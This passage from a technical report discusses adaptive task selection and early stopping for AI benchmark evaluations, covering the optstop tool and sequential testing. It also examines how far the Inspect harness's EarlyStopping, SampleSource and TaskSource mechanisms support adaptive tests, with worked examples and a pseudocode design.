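| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

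Adaptive selection saved at least 80% of the prompts wherever it reached 0.90. Random selection did just as well on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive selection to help most where discrimination varies widely between prompts, but SafetyBench has some of the widest variation of the six benchmarks, so an evaluator can't rely on that variation to predict whether adaptive selection will help.

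Ranking models on AIR-Bench with only six prompts is impressive, but the result is almost useless as a safety check because six prompts can cover at most six of the benchmark's 314 risk categories. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model is safe enough. An evaluator could require a minimum number of prompts from each category, as Almond and colleagues did with common and rare Chinese characters, but even one per category would take 314 prompts, more than fifty times as many as the ranking needed.

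Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets, choosing each prompt to reduce uncertainty about the calibration models as much as possible. These saved 80% to 92% on most of the benchmarks where adaptive selection saved 80% to 95%. A fixed subset doesn't need a message from summary scoring to activity selection, so any harness that accepts a list of samples can run it. It also gives every model the same test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* warns that adaptive selection gives models different tests, which makes models harder to compare and results harder to reproduce. For a public leaderboard, a fixed subset seems the better choice.

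### Small sets of expensive agent tasks

The studies of task selection above use short questions and prompts, and Spagliardi and colleagues leave agents to future work. Savings would be most valuable for agent tasks, but those are also the hardest tasks to build an item bank for. AISI's runs cost an average of $10 each with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, calibrating 40 tasks on 100 models, about as many models as Hofmann and colleagues used, would cost $40,000 if each model attempted each task once.

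A small bank also limits precision. For example, the 40 tasks might all have a discrimination of 1.5 and difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4. For a model of ability 0, the 20 tasks closest to its level would give a standard error of about 0.38, and all 40 would give 0.37. An adaptive test could therefore skip half the tasks and lose almost no precision, but it could never reach the target of 0.3 because the bank has too few tasks near the model's level.

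Adaptive selection can also make an evaluation slower if each task is chosen only after the previous one is graded. Twenty tasks of eight hours each take eight hours if they run in parallel, but nearly a week if they run one at a time. Choosing tasks in batches shortens the wait, but the choices within a batch can then use only the results of earlier batches.

### Stopping without an item bank

AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that new or safety-critical benchmarks may not have calibrated banks. The institute therefore built optstop, an open-source tool that works with Inspect and determines when to stop testing but does not choose the tasks. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes the tool's rules and how he tested them.

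optstop can stop repeating a single item, or end the test of one model on one benchmark and skip whatever remains. For the second decision it uses a hierarchical Bayesian model. With right-or-wrong grades, each item has its own probability of success, and the model assumes that the log-odds of these probabilities follow a bell curve, whose centre and width it estimates from all the items together. The estimate for an item with only two attempts stays close to the group's average, while one with ten attempts depends more on its own results. This lets optstop combine items that it stopped at different times.

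After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the success rate with 97% probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right. Its precision rule ends the test when this interval is narrower than a chosen width. A width of 0.05, for example, means a margin of 2.5 percentage points either way. For cases where the test can't reach the chosen width, a stabilisation rule fits a line to the recent widths and ends the test when they have almost stopped shrinking. If neither rule is met, the test runs to the end of its planned budget.

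Pilditch tested optstop on three kinds of score at three levels of performance. Each of the nine settings had about 200 items with ten attempts per item, or about 2,000 attempts per setting. Every evaluation ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so he could compare the score at that point with the full score from the same run.

Stopping early saved 59% to 84% of attempts for right-or-wrong grades, 57% to 92% for ratings from 0 to 10, and 93% to 97% for continuous scores. A right-or-wrong grade carries less information than a continuous score, so it takes more attempts to reach the same precision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early score differed from the full one by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. All the savings came from optstop's main rules, which stop testing when an estimate is narrow or settled. Pilditch found that the stabilisation rule, at its default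 settings, would not have stopped any of the nine runs.

Ten attempts per item is a lot, and Pilditch notes that evaluations planned with fewer will save less. He also checked random samples of the same size as the runs optstop had stopped early. For right-or-wrong and continuous scores, the random samples' averages were within 0.017 of the full result. An evaluator who had guessed the right number of attempts would therefore have done about as well, but optstop is useful because nobody knows that number in advance.

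In a simulation with right-or-wrong grades, optstop's intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, when they should have done so 94% of the time. The method also assumes that items arrive in random order, which users have to turn on in Inspect. Adaptive task selection breaks that assumption, so an evaluator can't simply add optstop to Fluid Benchmarking. ATLAS avoids the conflict by using the same item response model to choose items and to decide when to stop.

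### When a rare success matters most

In a test for dangerous capabilities, one success in a hundred attempts may be the most important result, and early stopping can easily miss it. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 30% chance of failing 120 independent attempts in a row, and a long run of failures makes the estimated success rate look very precise.

optstop therefore demands more evidence when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. It multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 0.05 effectively becomes 0.01. The nine settings didn't test this safeguard, because the weakest model in them succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the test stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With it, the test continued for 910 attempts and estimated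 0.8%.

However, that simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, while the default limit is 1%. An estimate of 2.7% is above the default limit, so if optstop uses the same estimate to decide whether caution is necessary, the default settings might have let the test stop after 120 attempts. Evaluators looking for rare successes can raise the limit or put the critical tasks in a separate group with stricter settings.

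Adaptive task selection has a similar weakness but no such safeguard. In the earlier example, the task that a model would solve 5% of the time gave only 0.10 units of information, so the selection rule would leave it until last. That is sensible for estimating ability, but not for finding out whether a model can ever carry out a particular attack. Evaluators should probably run every task that tests for such an attack and choose adaptively only among the rest.

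### Checking the results repeatedly

If an evaluator compares two equally good models at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant difference, they will find a false difference about 14% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a method from clinical trials, which applies the same stricter threshold at every check. For five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall risk of a false difference at 5%. The evaluator has to fix the number of checks in advance.

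Arviv and colleagues applied the method to stored results from 206 models that process both images and text, on a benchmark of 14,400 examples. Stopping at a margin of 2.5 points either way saved 80% of the examples, and stopping at 1.5 points saved about half. Going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 narrowed the interval's full width only from 2.9 to 2.7 points.

optstop had the same target of 2.5 points, though with 97% intervals instead of 95%. The percentages still aren't comparable, because each is a share of what somebody had planned to run. Arviv and colleagues needed about 2,900 examples, while optstop needed roughly 320 to 820 attempts for right-or-wrong grades. If a test needs 800 attempts, an evaluator who planned 2,000 saves 60%, and one who planned 1,000 saves 20%.

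The saving also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50, stopping each test as soon as one model was clearly better. Pairs more than two points apart usually needed at most 40% of the examples, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed them all. The method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, though it could use far more examples on the difficult pairs. In another trial, testing only whether a new model was at least two points better than the current one took 63% of the examples on average.

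Pilditch doesn't correct for repeated checks. He argues that a Bayesian estimate depends on the data and the prior assumptions, not on why the evaluator stopped, although he concedes that this doesn't strictly hold for optstop's decisions about single items. Arviv and colleagues instead control how often the procedure would be wrong over many uses. That guarantee is more useful to an organisation that approves or blocks one model after another. But it covers only one comparison at a time, and they did not adjust for making 1,000 of them.

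## How far can present harnesses run an adaptive test?

An adaptive test needs a harness that lets the results of finished samples affect what runs next. Inspect, which calls a whole test a task, now has three mechanisms for this. `EarlyStopping` skips planned samples, `SampleSource` creates samples while a task is running, and `TaskSource` creates tasks during a run. All three pass results to code written by the evaluation's author, but none supplies a running estimate of the model's ability.

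| Mechanism | First version | What the author's code can do | What Inspect passes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `EarlyStopping` | 0.3.154 (14 December 2025) | Skip planned samples or epochs | The scores of each finished sample, with its identifier and epoch |
| `TaskSource` | 0.3.241 (22 June 2026) | Add tasks to a run | Each finished sample, and the log of each finished task |
| `SampleSource` | 0.3.250 (28 July 2026) | Add samples to a task | The full record of each finished sample |

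### Skipping planned samples

UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes four methods that an author has to write, which Inspect calls at fixed points.

1. At the start, `start_task()` receives the task's specification, the full list of samples and the number of epochs.
2. Before each sample runs, `schedule_sample()` receives its identifier and epoch. It returns nothing to let the sample run, or an `EarlyStop` object, with an optional reason, to skip it.
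3. After each sample, `complete_sample()` receives its scores.
4. At the end, `complete_task()` returns anything the author wants to add to the log.

The log also lists every skipped sample. The UK AI Security Institute says that since version 0.3.262 (2 September 2026), `inspect score` has reported these samples too, so a partial run no longer looks complete after re-scoring.

The documentation's example skips samples at random, and its comments mark where authors should add their own score-tracking code. An author who wants to stop at a certain precision therefore has to write the statistics as well. optstop, AISI's stopping tool, uses this interface and keeps its own Bayesian estimate. As Pilditch explains, it treats grades as right or wrong by default, so the user has to declare which tasks use a rating scale. Summary scoring thus happens inside a component for activity selection, while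 Inspect's own reducers and metrics still calculate the reported score.

The statistics in optstop work whether or not they control the run. AISI suggests first running optstop on a finished evaluation, then in a "shadow mode" that only reports what it would have saved, and only then letting it stop a live run.

`EarlyStopping` is less suitable for choosing tasks, because `schedule_sample()` can only accept or reject the next sample in line. Suppose the first estimate of a model's ability is 0, and a task of difficulty 2 comes up. The code skips it because the model would probably fail. Twenty samples later the estimate has risen to 2, which makes that task ideal, but Inspect can't go back to it unless the task has another epoch to come.

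### Adding samples and tasks

A `SampleSource` takes the place of the dataset. According to UK AISI's *Sample Sources*, Inspect first calls `initial_samples()` to get the starting samples, called the seed. Each time a sample finishes, Inspect calls `sample_complete()`, which can return more samples. When no samples are still running, Inspect calls `next_samples()`, which returns more samples or ends the task.

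Version 0.3.267 (22 September 2026) added a fourth method, `sample_abandoned()`, which reports samples that someone cancelled before Inspect had logged anything for them. In earlier versions, code waiting for the result of such a sample could stall.

`TaskSource` works the same way one level up. UK AISI's *Task Sources* describes `initial_tasks()`, `next_tasks()`, a `sample_complete()` that also receives the task each sample came from, and a `task_complete()` that receives the finished task's log. In one example, the source starts with an easy task and adds a harder one if the model's accuracy is at least 0.8.

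That accuracy comes from Inspect's own metrics, so `TaskSource` is the only one of the three mechanisms that passes a result of summary scoring to activity selection. An author could replace accuracy with a custom metric that estimates ability from the difficulties in the samples' metadata. But each estimate would cover only one task, so the source would still have to combine estimates from successive tasks. Choosing ten questions at a time would also produce a separate log for each batch. `eval_set` and `eval_retry`, which can retry failed evaluations, don't accept a `TaskSource`.

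### Why accuracy misleads on an adaptive run

The main example for `SampleSource` is a test that gets harder until the model fails. It starts with a sample of difficulty 1 and adds a sample at the next level after each pass, up to level 10.

Suppose a model passes levels 1 and 2 and would fail all the others. The test runs three samples, the model passes two, and Inspect reports an accuracy of 2/3, or 67%. On the full set of ten levels, the same model would score 2/10, or 20%. A model that can pass only the first eight levels would score 89% on the adaptive test and 80% on the full set. The adaptive test therefore reduces the gap between the two models from 60 points to 22.

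Accuracy is a worse measure when the test starts in the middle. Suppose the test starts at level 5, moves up after a pass and down after a failure, and stops when it has found the model's limit. A model that can pass four levels fails level 5 and passes level 4, while a model that can pass five levels passes level 5 and fails level 6, so both score 50%. Any test that keeps matching difficulty to ability pushes accuracy towards 50%, however strong the model is.

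In these examples, the evaluator could report the highest level passed. For the first model that is level 2, which gives the same information as the full set from three samples. But real models are less consistent. Suppose a model passes each of the first eight levels 90% of the time and always fails the last two. It passes all eight in 43% of runs (0.9⁸), because a single unlucky failure ends the test. On average it passes 5.1 levels before its first failure, although it would pass 7.2 of the ten on the full set. To recover from an unlucky failure, the test has to continue past it, so it needs a better rule than "stop at the first failure".

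Another example in the documentation adds harder samples as long as the average of all scores so far is at least 0.8. The test stops for a model that passes its first sample and fails its second, but continues for one that passes its first nine and fails the next two. The rule therefore allows more failures after a long run of easy samples, even though results on easy samples are weak evidence of how the model will do on hard ones. An ability estimate would account for each sample's difficulty, but the evaluation's author has to write it.

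### Limits of a SampleSource

With more than one epoch, follow-up samples multiply. Inspect calls `sample_complete()` after every epoch, and each sample the method returns runs for all the epochs. UK AISI warns that with two epochs, the escalation example would add two samples for each one the model passes. Level 1 would have two runs, level 2 four, and level 3 eight. The model that can pass two levels would make 14 attempts instead of 6, and its accuracy would fall from 67% to 43% because a larger share of the attempts would be at level 3. A model that passes everything would make 2,046 attempts instead of 20.

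An author can avoid this by responding only to the first epoch, but then the second doesn't affect what comes next. It is better to wait for both epochs to finish and then decide once.

The log's `dataset` field lists only the seed, so in the escalation example it shows one sample when three have run. The results contain the true total, but tools that treat the `dataset` field as the number of planned samples will undercount. The log also omits the levels the source could have selected but didn't, so a reader can't check whether the selection was good.

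Early stopping requires a fixed set of samples, so it doesn't work with a `SampleSource`. An author who wants to choose tasks and also stop at a certain precision has to write both rules in the source. optstop can't supply the stopping rule through its usual interface.

Retries can also corrupt an ability estimate. When Inspect retries a task, it reuses the finished samples and calls `sample_complete()` again for each one, on the same source object. If that object updates an estimate with every call, it counts those results twice. Storing each result under its sample identifier and epoch prevents this, because a repeated result then replaces the earlier copy.

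### Fifty samples at once

Inspect normally runs samples in parallel, up to the limit set by `max_samples`. This conflicts with using the latest results to choose each sample. Suppose a source starts with 50 samples and adds another whenever one finishes. It chooses the 51st sample with one result and the 100th with 50, and each time 49 earlier samples are still running. At its strictest threshold, ATLAS needed only 41 to 70 questions per model, so most or all of a test that length would be chosen before the first result arrived.

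Old ability estimates make item choices less efficient, but they don't make the final estimate wrong. Under Bayes' theorem, the order in which results arrive doesn't affect that estimate, as long as they all arrive.

A more serious problem is that the first results come from the fastest samples. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks in the seed in about an hour, but works on the others until it reaches a four-hour limit. After an hour and a half, every available result is a success, so the source greatly overestimates the agent's ability and chooses tasks that are too hard. Randomising the order of the samples, as optstop requires, doesn't solve this, because it doesn't change which samples finish first.

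`EarlyStopping` has a milder version of the conflict. Since version 0.3.167 (29 January 2026), Inspect has called `schedule_sample()` only once there is room to run the sample, so the decision can use more recent results. But `EarlyStopping` can't stop samples already running. With 50 in progress, up to 49 continue after the result that satisfied the stopping rule.

Another 49 attempts add little to a test that needs hundreds. In Pilditch's tests of continuous scores, however, optstop needed only 54 to 142 attempts, so another 49 could nearly double the shortest run. His savings figures count only the attempts collected up to the stopping decision, so a highly parallel live run would save somewhat less.

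Batches are a good compromise. Inspect calls `next_samples()` only when nothing is running, so a source that returns ten samples at a time always has all the earlier results, including those from samples that were slow to fail. However, some capacity sits idle until the slowest sample in the batch finishes.

The table compares batch sizes for a model of ability 2 when the evaluator's first guess is 0. Every task has a discrimination of 1.5, and the target is a standard error of 0.3. Tasks in the first batch have a difficulty of 0 and give only 0.10 units of information each. For simplicity, all later tasks match the model's ability and give 0.56 units each.

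| Batch size | Tasks needed | Batches | Total time at 8 hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 7 days |
| 10 | 28 | 3 | 24 hours |
| 50 | 61 | 2 | 16 hours |

The estimate in the first row is too optimistic, because one answer isn't enough to correct a bad guess. Even so, batches of ten use only seven more tasks than choosing one at a time and save six days. Batches of 50 save another eight hours but need more than twice as many tasks as batches of ten. If the first ten tasks were spread evenly from difficulty −2 to 2, they would give about twice as much information about this model as ten tasks of difficulty 0.

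Evaluators with many models to test can also run one sample at a time for each model and test the models in parallel. This keeps the machines busy without relying on outdated estimates, provided each model has its own source.

### Adaptive testing in other harnesses

HELM's adaptive mode provides an ability estimate and a bank of question difficulties, both of which Inspect lacks. The mode runs through a separate program with one built-in selection rule. In Truong and colleagues' example, HELM tests GPT-2 on MMLU with an initial ability of 0 and a limit of 50 questions. Inspect lets authors write any selection rule but leaves the ability estimate to them.

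NeMo Evaluator, lm-evaluation-harness and Harbor have no documented equivalent. A user can still run an adaptive test in batches from outside the harness. For example, lm-evaluation-harness accepts a list of item numbers, so a script could run ten items, read the saved results, update an estimate, and start another run with ten more. The main drawback is that the harness has to restart for every batch, which can be slow if it has to load a large model each time.

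Inspect has also made this approach easier. Since version 0.3.270 (25 September 2026), `eval_set` can detect samples added to a dataset after the last run and run only those, provided all the old samples are still there with the same identifiers. A script could therefore extend a test batch by batch without using a `SampleSource`.

### A modular design

An adaptive test could keep the four processes separate by putting the scoring record in its own component. Activity selection would read the current estimate from that component instead of calculating it. The sketch below uses the method names of a `SampleSource`.

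```
# Summary scoring
estimate(results):
    return ability, error      # from scores and item parameters

record.add(sample):
    if sample has a score:
        results[sample.id, sample.epoch] = score, item parameters

record.query():
    return estimate(results), number of results

# Activity selection
sample_complete(sample):
    record.add(sample)

next_samples():
    ability, error, n = record.query()
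    if error < 0.3 or no unused tasks remain:
        log_decision("stop", ability, error, n)
        return None
    batch = up to 10 unused tasks most informative at this ability
    log_decision("run", batch, ability, error, n)
    return batch
```

The check for a score is there because Inspect also calls `sample_complete()` when an operator cancels a running sample. Without the check, the cancellation might count as a failure in the record.

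Each task's library entry would hold its item parameters, difficulty and discrimination. It should also name the scaffold, grader and models used to estimate them. This information could prevent a difficulty estimated in one scaffold from being used to score an agent running in another. In Inspect, these values can go in a sample's metadata.

The `estimate()` function should also be the task's headline metric. Otherwise the log would still show 67% for the model that passed two levels out of ten. Using the same function during and after the run would also give anyone who re-scores the log an ability estimate based on the new grades.

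Inspect already does some summary scoring during a run. Since version 0.3.261 (30 August 2026), the command `inspect ctl task score` has graded the unfinished samples and combined them with the finished ones to produce interim metrics. The person who runs the command gets these metrics, but no `SampleSource` method receives them. Passing them to a `SampleSource` would be a fairly small change, although an adaptive test should probably leave out the grades of unfinished samples.

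The decision log would record the information available to the selection code at each choice, including how many results it had. For a `SampleSource`, an author can put most of this in the metadata of each chosen sample, which Inspect saves with the sample. The decision to stop has no accompanying sample, so it needs a separate file. `EarlyStopping` handles this better, because Inspect logs the reasons for skipping samples and whatever `complete_task()` returns.

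With this log, another evaluator could check that the selection rule worked as described, or try a different rule on the same results. But if the new rule chooses a task that the model never attempted, the evaluator has to run that task before continuing.
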